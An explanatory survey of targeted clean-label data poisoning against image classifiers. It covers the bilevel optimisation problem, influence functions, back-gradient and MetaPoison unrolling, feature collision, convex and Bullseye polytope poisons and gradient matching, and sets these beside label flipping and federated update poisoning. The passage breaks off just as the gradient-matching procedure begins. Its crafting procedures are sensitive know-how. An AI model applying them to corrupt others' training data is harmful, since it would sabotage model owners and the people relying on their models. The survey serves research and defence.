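# Targeted data poisoning of neural networks with crafted training samples, compared with poisoning of labels and of federated updates

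## What is a targeted data-poisoning attack, and where can an attacker interfere with training?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some of the training samples so that when someone else unknowingly trains a model on them, it makes errors that suit the attacker. A targeted data-poisoning attack aims to make the model give one chosen input a chosen wrong label while leaving all other predictions unchanged. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the first known poisoning attack was in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms.

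Attackers can interfere with training because few organisations produce all their own training data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker can leave an altered picture on the web and wait for a data-collection bot to pick it up. They also describe a retailer who wants a company's spam filter to block a competitor's messages. Although the retailer cannot edit the competitor's emails, it can send its own to people inside the company, and these may end up in the filter's training set.

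### Training by gradient descent

A neural network that classifies images is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. It takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a score for each possible label. Training means finding good values for θ. The trainer defines a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label of a training sample a low score, and looks for parameters that make the average loss L(θ) over the training set small. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows. Gradient descent therefore takes a small step the other way,

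θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step, and repeats this many times. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at each step would be slow, so the training program usually draws a small random group of samples, a mini-batch, and uses the average gradient of that group. One pass through all the data is an epoch. For an attacker the important point is that a training sample influences the finished network only through the steps to which it contributes. Whoever alters a sample bends some of those steps.

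Training from scratch starts from random parameters, while fine-tuning adapts a network already trained on other data to a new task. The poisoning literature often uses "fine-tuning" in a stricter sense, in which the layers that turn an image into a list of features stay frozen and only the classification layer on top of them learns. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, adopts this stricter sense, and Shafahi and colleagues call the same arrangement transfer learning. They contrast it with "end-to-end" training, which also begins from pretrained parameters but lets all layers change. Frozen features give the attacker a fixed target, and attacks that rely on them are much less effective when all layers can change.

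### An otter that should pass for a dog

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a targeted data-poisoning attack with an attacker who wants an image classifier to label one particular photograph of an otter as "dog". The attacker can't edit that photograph or access the trained network, but can alter some of the labrador retriever pictures in the training set. In the demonstration, the attacker alters 0.1% of the training images and changes no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The altered pictures still look like labradors, so people label them correctly. The victim trains a network from scratch on the whole training set and finds no problem when checking its accuracy, but the network labels the otter photograph as "dog".

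The otter photograph is the *target sample*, which is not in the training set and is never altered. "Dog" is the *poison class*, the wrong label that the attacker wants the otter to receive. The altered labradors are *crafted poisons*. The attacker used numerical optimisation to choose the changes to their pixels, so that training on them moves the parameters roughly where training on the otter labelled "dog" would. Because the labradors keep the label that a human would give them, this is a *clean-label attack*.

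Two limits keep such an attack inconspicuous. The *perturbation bound*, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel, here 8. The *poison budget* is the share or number of training samples that the attacker may corrupt, here 0.1%. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a budget of 1% unless they specify otherwise. This amounts to 500 pictures on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. They count an attempt as successful only if the network assigns the target sample to the poison class. If the network outputs "beaver" for the otter, the prediction is wrong but the attack has failed. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed by this criterion.

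An attacker who controlled the labels could add the otter photograph to the training set with the label "dog", and the network would probably memorise the mistake. NIST gives this as the reason researchers study targeted poisoning mostly in the clean-label setting, where the attacker can submit samples but does not control their labels. For example, human annotators may label every picture as it appears to them, and in malware detection the labels often come from third-party antivirus software.

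Leaving other predictions unchanged is partly a requirement of a targeted attack and partly an observed result. Shafahi and colleagues poisoned a dog-versus-fish classifier with frozen features 1,099 times, using a different target each time. Accuracy on the test images started at 99.5% and fell by 0.2% on average and 0.4% at worst, so a victim who monitored only overall accuracy would hardly have noticed any of these attacks. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) link this small drop to the capacity of deep networks, which can memorise outliers without getting noticeably worse on ordinary samples.

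### Neighbouring attacks

Several other attacks also make a model predict the wrong label, and the literature does not always distinguish them. What the attacker alters and which predictions change are usually enough to tell them apart.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Which predictions change | With otters and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | Training data | That of the target sample | One otter photograph comes out as "dog" |
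| Untargeted attack | Training data | As many as possible | Otters, dogs and everything else come out wrong more often |
| Backdoor attack | Training data and test input | Those of all inputs that carry a trigger pattern | Any photograph with a certain coloured patch comes out as "dog" |
| Adversarial example | Test input | That of the altered input | The attacker retouches the otter photograph until a cleanly trained network outputs "dog" |

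An untargeted attack, also called an availability attack, is partly self-defeating because the victim can usually detect it from the drop in accuracy. An adversarial example requires no access to the training data, but the attacker has to control the input when the model is used, which is often impossible. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of face recognition at a staffed security desk, where an attacker cannot alter the camera image.

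Backdoor attacks are the attacks most similar to targeted poisoning. According to NIST, they are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and test data. But Geiping and colleagues note that the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance which inputs to have misclassified, because the trigger works on images that did not exist at training time. Xu and colleagues exclude backdoors from their analysis, arguing that the difficulty of a backdoor depends largely on the choice of trigger and much less on the properties of the target sample.

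The word "targeted" also has a wider use, especially in work on federated learning. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) treats "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives backdoors as its example of targeted attacks. Some attacks fall between the two senses and fit neither row of the table well. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) cites an attack that makes a model label all green cars as birds. This attack works on unedited photographs, so the attacker doesn't need to control the test input, but it changes the label of a whole family of inputs rather than a single photograph. A success rate for a "targeted" attack can therefore refer to one image, a family of images or every input that bears a trigger.

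*Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* also present *label flipping*, which changes the labels of training samples but not their content, as a form of untargeted attack. This confuses an attack's method with its goal. Label flipping can lower overall accuracy, but NIST also describes it as an effective targeted attack wherever the attacker controls the labels.

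### One round of federated learning

In the otter example a single party holds all the training data, whereas in federated learning the data is spread across many parties and each keeps its own. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for data on mobile phones, such as typed text and private photographs. The phones, or more generally the *clients*, train on their own data, and a central server combines the results. Wang and colleagues list later applications, including phone keyboards from Google and Apple, the detection of money laundering and the analysis of medical images. Depending on the system, the clients may be millions of phones or a few dozen hospitals or companies.

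The standard procedure, federated averaging, runs in rounds. One round goes as follows:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current parameters θ.
2. Each of these clients trains on its own data, starting from θ, with ordinary mini-batch gradient descent for one or more epochs. Client i arrives at its own parameters θᵢ.
3. Each client returns an update, the difference Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ.
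4. The server takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to the model: θ ← θ + Σ pᵢ Δᵢ. The weights pᵢ sum to one, and McMahan and colleagues set them in proportion to the number of training samples that each client holds.

Then the server starts the next round with the new θ. The formula in step 4 is an *aggregation rule*. The plain average is the simplest such rule; robust rules limit the effect of outliers. Under the plain average, if 100 clients with equally large datasets take part, each update enters the model at one hundredth of its size. An attacker with a single client therefore starts with little influence, and with even less when the clients are phones. According to Wang and colleagues, typically less than 1% of phones can connect at any given time. A phone may well take part only once during training.

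The server, however, never sees the clients' data. If the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, the server does not see individual updates either. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that attacks on federated learning therefore need not be clean-label, because the victim cannot inspect the attacker's samples. The changes to the labrador images have to be subtle enough to get past a human observer in the centralised case, but not when the images stay on the attacker's own phone.

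### Three points of interference

An attacker can interfere with this pipeline by changing the content of the samples, their labels or the updates. The content and labels are set before local training begins in step 2, and the update is produced afterwards and sent to the server in step 3. To make the model classify the otter photograph as "dog", an attacker with one client could alter the pixels of the labradors in its local dataset, relabel its otter pictures as dogs without changing their pixels, or leave the data unchanged and send the server a false Δᵢ. *Federated Learning* (2025) draws the same distinctions and adds that an attacker need not be a client to falsify an update, because anyone who controls a communication link can replace the parameters in transit.

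Sending false updates, or *update-level poisoning*, is most often called model poisoning, though NIST also uses that term for attacks in which suppliers insert malicious code into a model. Another name, "Byzantine attack", comes from the study of distributed systems. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) explains that a Byzantine fault is one in which a component can produce arbitrary output. In centralised training, an attacker normally cannot send false updates, because the victim computes all gradients on its own machines. The exception is when the victim hands all of the training to an untrusted contractor.

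The point of interference also determines what a poison budget measures. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) contrasts traditional poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts some fraction of the data, with a scenario in which the attacker controls exactly one client. Controlling one per cent of the clients differs from corrupting one per cent of the samples, even when both involve the same amount of data, because an attacker who controls clients can also decide what they transmit.

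Poisoned data also reach the server as an update. A client with relabelled otters runs step 2 exactly as the protocol prescribes and returns the result. A client that poisons the update itself can skip step 2 and send any list of numbers, including any update that poisoned data could produce and possibly others. For this reason, Wang and colleagues class data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, and *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) likewise holds that model poisoning subsumes it. When they wrote, Wang and colleagues considered it still unknown how much an attacker is limited in practice by being able to poison only the data.

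In return, data poisoning requires less of the attacker, who only has to influence the data a client collects and can leave its training software intact. It can even happen without an attacker, since, as Wang and colleagues note, data collection is often noisy and can produce outliers unintentionally. A client that mislabels otters by accident returns the same update as one that does so on purpose, so the server cannot tell the two apart from the update alone.

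## What optimisation problem does the attacker face?

In the otter example, the attacker edits labradors in order to change the label of an otter, and the only connection between the two is a training run that someone else carries out. To choose good pixel changes, the attacker has to work out how each change would alter the trained network. This is a *bilevel problem*, an optimisation problem one of whose constraints is the solution of another optimisation problem. In a notation close to that of Geiping and colleagues, the attacker looks for

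min over δ of ℓ(F(xₜ, θ(δ)), yₚ)

subject to

θ(δ) ∈ argmin over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(F(xᵢ + δᵢ, θ), yᵢ).

F(x, θ) is the set of scores that a network with parameters θ gives to the possible labels of an image x, and ℓ is the loss on a single sample. The target sample is xₜ (here, the otter photograph), and the poison class is yₚ (here, "dog"). The training set has N samples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and δᵢ is the attacker's change to the pixels of sample i. The poison budget limits how many δᵢ can be nonzero, and the perturbation bound keeps every entry of δᵢ between −ε and ε. The attacker does not change the labels yᵢ.

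The second line is the inner problem, which the victim solves by training. Its solution is the set of parameters with the lowest average loss on the poisoned data, written θ(δ) because it depends on the attacker's changes, δ. The first line is the outer problem, which the attacker tries to solve. Geiping and colleagues call the quantity in it the *adversarial loss*, which is small when the trained network gives the otter a high score for "dog". The attacker can influence θ only by choosing δ.

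Only the clean samples in the inner problem protect the other predictions. An attacker who wants more certainty can also include those predictions in the outer problem. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) defines the attacker's loss over a set of samples with labels the attacker chooses, some of which may be correct.

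### An average with one poison

The same two levels appear in a problem small enough to solve by hand. A learner with a single parameter θ estimates a mean from 99 clean numbers that average 0 and one poison z. If the loss on each number is half its squared distance from θ, the average loss is lowest at the mean of all 100 numbers, so training gives θ(z) = z/100. With the poison at 5, the estimate is 0.05.

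Suppose the attacker wants an estimate of 0.1. The derivative of the estimate with respect to the poison is 1/100, so raising the poison by 1 raises the estimate by 0.01. The estimate is 0.05 too low, so the attacker has to raise the poison by 5, to 10. The attacker could instead use two poisons at 5.05, which would bring the total to 101 numbers and the estimate to 10.1/101 = 0.1. If the learner threw out every number above 6, it would remove the single poison at 10 but not the pair. A larger poison budget can therefore make up for a tighter bound on each poison's value.

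The problem is harder for neural networks in two ways. In the example, the derivative is 1/100 wherever the poison lies, so one calculation gives the answer. In a network, the derivative changes as the poison moves, so the attacker has to take small steps and recompute it after each one. There is also no formula like z/100 for a trained network's parameters, which are defined only by the training procedure.

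### Differentiating through training

An attacker can still obtain the derivative without such a formula, provided that training ends exactly at a minimum. Let x be the content of one poison and L(θ, x) the average training loss. At a minimum the gradient of L with respect to θ is zero. If x moves slightly and the victim trains again, the gradient at the new minimum is again zero, so the change caused directly by x and the change caused by the shift in θ must cancel:

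H · dθ/dx + M = 0, and hence dθ/dx = −H⁻¹M.

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to every pair of parameters. M is the mixed derivative, which measures how the gradient changes when the poison changes. In the averaging example H is 1 and M is −1/100, which gives 1/100 as before. The chain rule then gives the quantity the attacker needs, the effect of the poison on the adversarial loss A:

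dA/dx = −(∇A)ᵀ H⁻¹ M.

Roughly, M describes how strongly the poison pushes on each parameter, and H describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists changes to the parameters. A poison has the most effect when it pushes in a direction that the other samples resist only weakly and that also changes the target sample's score.

The main difficulty is the size of the Hessian H. For a network with p parameters, H has p² entries, and inverting it takes a number of operations proportional to p³. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested a small digit classifier with just over 450,000 parameters, whose Hessian would have about 200 billion entries. The attacker can use a well-known shortcut and solve Hv = ∇A iteratively with the conjugate gradient method, which requires only products of H with a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient.

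The shortcut saves memory and time but still assumes that training reaches a minimum. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that the gradient can be inaccurate if training stops even a little early, and victims usually stop training deep networks long before the loss reaches an exact minimum. H may also have no inverse at the point where training stops. The loss of a deep network has many minima, so even an exact derivative would describe only the one that a particular run reached, and the victim's run will start from different random parameters.

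### Support vector machines and influence functions

The formula first worked on models that have a single minimum. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. Only the training points at or inside the margin determine this boundary, and it shifts smoothly as one of them moves. The attacker copies a sample from one class, gives it the label of the other, and then changes its pixels in small steps, retraining the classifier after each one. The attack was untargeted and was meant to raise the error on a separate set of 500 samples.

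On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training samples, a single crafted point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs shown. Mislabelling a point without optimising it raised the error much less. During the optimisation, a 7 labelled as 1 gradually came to look like a 1. These results assume an attacker who knows all the training data and can add poisons equal to about 1% of it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found that the attack weakened when they enlarged the training set but kept the share of poisons at 3%.

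Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, obtained the same derivative using influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s and 1980s that estimates how a model would change if one training point counted slightly more or less. They mainly wanted to explain predictions by finding the training samples responsible for them, but an attacker can use the same calculation to alter a training image so that the loss on a chosen test image rises. Koh and Liang remark that for continuous data this attack is mathematically the same as the one by Biggio and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless list influence-based and bilevel attacks as separate families.

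Koh and Liang tried the attack on a dog-versus-fish classifier with 1,800 training images. They used Inception v3, a large pretrained image network, and froze everything except its top layer. The network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They targeted each of the 591 in turn, looking for a change to a single training image that would flip the prediction, and found one for 335 (57%). Altering two training images for each target flipped 77% of the predictions, and altering ten flipped all but one.

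The setting suited the formula because the attacker knew the features exactly and, with the lower layers frozen, training amounts to logistic regression, which has a single minimum. The changes were also unusually small, because each altered image had to keep the same 8-bit pixel values as the original. The two images would be identical in an ordinary image file, so a real attacker would have to deliver the pixels at a higher precision.

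Koh and Liang also checked their estimates on a network with all layers trainable. The network had not converged, and they had to add a constant to the diagonal of H, a correction known as damping. Their estimates of the effect of removing single training points still had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of actual retraining. But this network had only 2,616 parameters, and attackers usually alter more than one point. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, argue that such first-order estimates can be inaccurate for groups of samples, because removing a group can change the parameters substantially.

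### Running the training backwards

Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the inner problem, which required an exact minimum, with a fixed number T of gradient descent steps. The parameters after T steps are an explicit function of the poison, so the attacker can differentiate them with the chain rule, working from the last step to the first. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory. *Back-gradient optimisation* avoids this by reversing gradient descent and reconstructing each earlier set of parameters from the one after it. Its running time is proportional to T.

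The method did considerable damage to small models. In a spam-filtering test with 100 training emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a network with ten hidden neurons to 25%. The attacker could also choose which mistake the model made. When poisons made up less than 4% of the training set, the error of logistic regression on the digit 8 rose from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the model misclassified 8s as 3s.

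The attack then failed on the digit classifier with 450,000 parameters. Ten crafted poisons among 1,000 training samples did not significantly increase its error, while the same number crafted against logistic regression raised that model's error from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient, at least in this simple case. The evidence was thin because the experiment covered only one network, three digits and five random splits of the data, with a poisoning budget of 1%. The attack was also untargeted.

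### MetaPoison

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, returned to the bilevel problem with a different diagnosis. An attacker who solves it very accurately for one network obtains poisons that fit that network's parameters at that moment of training and fail on any other. The victim's network will start from random parameters and process the data in a random order, neither of which the attacker knows. Huang and colleagues therefore accepted a cruder derivative and averaged it over many networks. These are *surrogate models*, which the attacker trains to stand in for the victim's. The procedure is as follows:

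1. The attacker trains 24 surrogate networks on clean data, each for a different number of epochs, so that together they cover the early and later stages of training.
2. The attacker copies each network and trains the copy for two steps on the data with the current poisons mixed in. With α as the learning rate, the copy's parameters go from θ₀ to θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(θ₀, δ) and then to θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L(θ₁, δ).
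3. The attacker computes the adversarial loss of the target sample at θ₂ and averages it over the 24 copies.
4. The attacker differentiates this average with respect to the pixels of the poisons, back through both training steps. The pixels then move a little in the direction that lowers the average, and the attacker trims any change that exceeds the bounds.
5. The attacker discards the copies and trains each surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. A surrogate that has reached the last stage starts again from new random parameters.

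The attacker repeats steps 2 to 5 sixty times. *Unrolling* means computing the parameters after a few training steps as a function of the poisons. Back-gradient optimisation does the same with many more steps. Huang and colleagues report 60 to 200 steps for the earlier attack on deep networks. Lu and colleagues describe both methods as versions of one algorithm, which yields the formula with H⁻¹ as the number of steps grows without limit.

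Huang and colleagues unroll only two training steps, although the victim takes thousands, for two reasons. Under mild conditions, the error of a short unrolling shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so the first few capture most of the derivative. Numerical errors also build up over a long unrolling. In their tests, one step gave worse poisons, two to nine gave about the same result, and twelve did slightly better. Averaging over surrogates mattered more than the number of steps. Poisons crafted on a single surrogate were ineffective, and success levelled off at around 24 surrogates. Restarting the surrogates from new random parameters raised the success rate from 51% to 60%.

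Two steps of training on the poisons are not enough to change the target's label. In a test with poisoned frogs and an airplane as the target, the average adversarial loss fell from about 9 to about 4 during crafting, but on this scale the target receives the poison class only below zero. The poisons move each surrogate slightly towards the attacker's goal, and these small changes add up over a full training run. An attacker can't judge the poisons by the crafting loss alone. The loss stopped falling after about 25 rounds of crafting, but the poisons kept improving for up to 200 rounds when Huang and colleagues tested them on newly trained victims.

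The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and two pairs of classes: poisoned dogs with a bird as the target, and poisoned frogs with an airplane as the target. The perturbation bound was 8, and the attacker could also shift colours slightly. For each pair, Huang and colleagues took the first ten test images of the target class and crafted a separate set of poisons for each image. They then trained six victim networks on each set for 200 epochs, starting from different random parameters. The 60 outcomes per setting come from only ten targets, so they are not independent.

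With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate was between 40% and 90% for every network type and class pair in these experiments. It was 72% for dogs and birds on ResNet20, a common 20-layer network. Success fell most as the budget shrank from 1% to 0.1%, though a single altered dog image was occasionally enough. Feature collision, which makes poisons imitate the target's features instead of solving the bilevel problem, never succeeded against victims trained from scratch. When the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network that the attacker knew, MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons, a budget of 0.05%.

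By default, the victim models were trained without data augmentation, which usually means randomly cropping and mirroring the training images. Adding it reduced the success rate somewhat. Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains models without revealing how, and succeeded in more than 15% of cases with budgets as low as 0.5%.

These results show that the bilevel approach can work on deep networks, but they do not fully refute the 2017 finding. When Huang and colleagues used MetaPoison for untargeted attacks, the error rose by only a few percentage points. They suggest that an objective covering many images places too many constraints on the same poisons. Lu and colleagues later reported more effective untargeted attacks on neural networks. They used the formula with H⁻¹, but alternated between updating the poisons and updating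 the model instead of training the model to a minimum each time.

MetaPoison's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Huang and colleagues report about six GPU-hours for 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, which is manageable. Geiping and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, count in epochs, because each training step involves the clean data as well as the poisons and takes about as much computation as a normal epoch. Each surrogate takes two unrolled steps and one clean step per round, differentiating doubles the work, and there are 60 rounds and 24 surrogates. With the initial training of the surrogates, the total is about 8,900 epochs, as much as training some 45 victims. Caching and parallel computing can reduce the waiting time, but Geiping and colleagues consider the method too computationally demanding for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Their own attack,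 gradient matching, needs one pretrained network and roughly one epoch of computation to craft the poisons.

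## How are poisoned samples crafted in practice?

MetaPoison differentiates through training steps on many surrogate models, which takes too much computation for large datasets. Two other families of attack need less computation because they don't simulate training. In both, the attacker keeps a pretrained network's parameters fixed and edits the poisons until they resemble the target sample, either in the features the network computes from them (feature-space attacks) or in the gradients they would contribute to a training step (gradient matching). Both work only if the resemblance persists through the victim's training.

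### Feature collision

The last layer of an image classifier is linear. The layers below it turn an image x into a feature vector φ(x), which has 2,048 entries in Inception v3, and the last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in the space of these vectors. Two images with nearly the same features therefore get nearly the same scores, however different they look. Shafahi and colleagues built the feature-collision attack on this property. The attacker picks a *base image* b from the poison class, for example a labrador, and computes the poison

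p = argmin over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(xₜ)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the target sample xₜ. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to the base image b, so that a person would still label it "dog", and β sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker repeatedly takes a gradient step of size λ to reduce the feature distance, then moves the resulting image x̂ back towards b by taking the weighted average (x̂ + λβb)/(1 + λβ).

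A clean network would classify the finished poison as an otter because it has an otter's features, but its label in the training set is "dog". When the victim trains the last layer, the decision boundary rotates until the poison lies on the dog side. The otter photograph has almost the same features, so it usually ends up on that side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the dog-versus-fish task that Koh and Liang had used, with all layers but the last frozen. A single poisoned image among 1,801 training images changed the target's label in all 1,099 attempts. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, and the median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. Koh and Liang's 57% success rate with one altered image is not directly comparable, because Shafahi and colleagues allowed larger pixel changes, up to 2 on the 255-point scale even in their pixel-bounded version.

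The perfect score is also partly due to the task. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so unless two images were identical, some choice of weights would classify every image correctly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that an attacker cannot generally expect 100% success, even with frozen features. The attack again succeeded on all 100 targets tested when cats were added as a third class, because this added more weights than images.

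### Fifty watermarked poisons

When all layers are trained, the network can also fit the poison by changing its features. Shafahi and colleagues demonstrated this with a small, pretrained CIFAR-10 network. They trained all its layers for ten more epochs on data that included one poisoned frog, crafted to make the network classify an airplane as a frog. Before this training, the frog and the airplane had nearly the same features. Afterwards, the poison's features were close to those of other frogs, the airplane's were still close to those of other airplanes, and the last layer's decision boundary had hardly moved. The initial match had relied on imperfections in the lower layers, which training on the correctly labelled poison corrected.

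To keep the poison and the target together, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it:

b ← γxₜ + (1 − γ)b.

They called this *watermarking* and mostly used an opacity γ of 30%. They also made each poison from a different base image, so that the network would have to find features that separated the target from a varied group of pictures. With 50 such poisons, the attack success rate was about 60% for making birds be classified as dogs and 53% for making airplanes be classified as frogs. In a test on one airplane, the attack failed when they left out the watermark, the optimisation or the variety of base images. When the attack worked, the target's features moved with those of the poisons into the region of the poison class, while the last-layer boundary barely changed.

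A watermark at 30% opacity only loosely fits the idea of a clean-label attack, because it can change a pixel by up to 77 on the 255-point scale, compared with 8 in the otter example. Shafahi and colleagues considered such watermarks hard to recognise in CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, but acknowledged that the poisoned frogs did not always look clean.

### Surrounding the target

Another weakness of feature collision is that the attacker must know the victim's feature layers. A poison that collides with the target in one network may be far from it in another. The attacker could try to make them collide in several surrogate networks at once, but each surrogate adds hundreds or thousands of feature values to match, and the optimisation then tends to leave visible traces of the target in the poison. In an example from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and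 colleagues, 2019), a fish's tail appears in a picture of a hook.

They therefore relaxed the requirement. A group of k poisons only has to surround the target in feature space, and none of them has to coincide with it. To see why this is enough, let a linear classifier choose "dog" over "otter" whenever the score s(φ) = w·φ + a is positive. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, φ(xₜ) = Σⱼ cⱼ φ(pⱼ), with weights cⱼ that are never negative and sum to one. Then the target's score is the same average of the poisons' scores:

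s(φ(xₜ)) = Σⱼ cⱼ s(φ(pⱼ)).

If every poison has a positive score, so does the target. Any linear classifier that labels all the poisons "dog" must therefore also label the otter "dog". The possible averages fill a *convex polytope* with the poisons at its corners, which is a line segment for two poisons and a triangle for three. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier gives all the poisons one label and the target another.

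The attacker looks for poisons pⱼ and weights cᵢⱼ that minimise

½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(xₜ) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(xₜ)‖²

within the perturbation bound. The index i runs over the surrogate networks, and each surrogate can have its own weights. The denominator stops a network with large feature values from dominating the sum. In each of up to 4,000 rounds, the attacker finds the best weights for the current poisons, takes one gradient step on the pixels and trims any change that exceeds the bound. Zhu and colleagues also switched off random neurons in the surrogates, a technique known as dropout, so that every round used slightly different networks.

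Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on networks pretrained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. The victim then retrained each network's last layer on 500 other images, including five ships poisoned to make the network classify one particular frog photograph as a ship. The test was repeated for 50 frogs. The attacker had 18 surrogate networks with six different architectures, but not the victim's parameters. Feature collision succeeded at most half the time on each of the eight victim networks. The convex polytope attack had a success rate near or above 50% on most of them, and two of the eight had architectures that were absent from the surrogates. However, Zhu and colleagues chose training settings that made the victim fit all 500 images closely, and the argument about averages applies only if the classifier assigns the poisons their own labels.

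### Aiming for the centre

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, identified a flaw in this objective. The loss reaches zero as soon as the target touches the polytope, so the optimisation never moves it further inside. The victim's features differ a little from those of the surrogates, and a target near the edge can easily fall outside. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore fixed every weight at 1/k and minimised

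Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(xₜ) − (1/k) Σⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(xₜ)‖².

This loss is zero only if the target's features equal the average of the poisons' features, which puts the target in the middle of the group. An experiment with nine sets of unequal weights tested whether the central position mattered or whether fixing the weights in advance was enough. Success generally rose as the weights became more equal.

Fixed weights also save time. Crafting five poisons took about 17 GPU-hours with the convex polytope, 15 of them spent searching for weights, but only 47 minutes with Bullseye Polytope. A slower variant, which averaged the features over three random dropout patterns, took 88 minutes and succeeded about 7 percentage points more often than the convex polytope when only the last layer was trainable. Most of these tests again tried to get frogs classified as ships. The average success rate was 41% over all 90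 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 47% for frogs and ships.

When the victim fine-tunes all layers, both attacks need poisons that surround the target at several depths of the network at once. When Zhu and colleagues surrounded the target only in the last feature layer, the success rate was almost zero overall and exactly zero on ResNet50, even though that architecture was among the surrogates. Using several depths raised success above 60% for every victim architecture represented among the surrogates, but GoogLeNet, which was not, remained difficult. With the same change, the slower variant of Bullseye Polytope outperformed the convex polytope attack by 27 percentage points on average and took 98 minutes instead of 1,180.

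### From fine-tuning to training from scratch

The victim models in all these "end-to-end" experiments start from pretrained parameters and are trained with small steps, so their features stay close to those of the surrogates. A victim model trained from scratch starts with random features and learns its final ones with the poisons already in the training set. The attacker's estimate of where the target lies relative to the poisons may therefore be wrong for most of training.

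Geiping and colleagues compared different objectives in the same crafting procedure, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. On a six-layer network with a loose perturbation bound of 32, the Bullseye objective succeeded in 79% of attempts and feature collision in 53%. On the 18-layer ResNet-18 with a bound of 16, those rates fell to 4% and 1%. Gradient matching succeeded in about 90% of attempts in both settings. The comparison does not isolate the effect of depth because the bound changed along with the network.

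How much a feature-space attack weakens when the victim trains from scratch depends on the dataset and the network. On a benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues published in 2020, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in less than 3% of from-scratch attempts on CIFAR-10 but in 44% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that the TinyImageNet rate was 12 percentage points higher than that of gradient matching.

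### Imitating a gradient

Gradient matching starts from the attack that would be easiest if the attacker controlled the labels: adding the otter photograph to the training set with the label "dog". Whenever the mislabelled otter appeared in a mini-batch, it would contribute the gradient

gₜ(θ) = ∇ℓ(F(xₜ, θ), yₚ)

with respect to the parameters θ. This is also the gradient of the adversarial loss, so each step against it would make the network more likely to output "dog". An attacker who cannot add the otter can try to get the same contribution from P altered labradors:

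(1/P) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(F(xᵢ + δᵢ, θ), yᵢ) ≈ gₜ(θ).

Ideally this would hold for every θ that the victim's network passes through. Geiping and colleagues consider that infeasible, because the lengths of gradients vary dramatically during training. They therefore match only the direction. With gₚ(δ) for the sum of the poisons' gradients, the attacker minimises

B(δ) = 1 − ⟨gₜ, gₚ(δ)⟩ / (‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ(δ)‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The gradients (1, 2) and (10, 20) give B = 0, a perfect match, although one is ten times as long as the other.

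Since θ contains the parameters of all layers, the match covers the whole network and not just its last feature layer. The altered labradors only have to push the parameters in the direction the mislabelled otter would, so they don't need to have an otter's features. In a network trained on such poisons, Geiping and colleagues found no collision between the features of the poisons and those of the target.

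The attack runs as follows:

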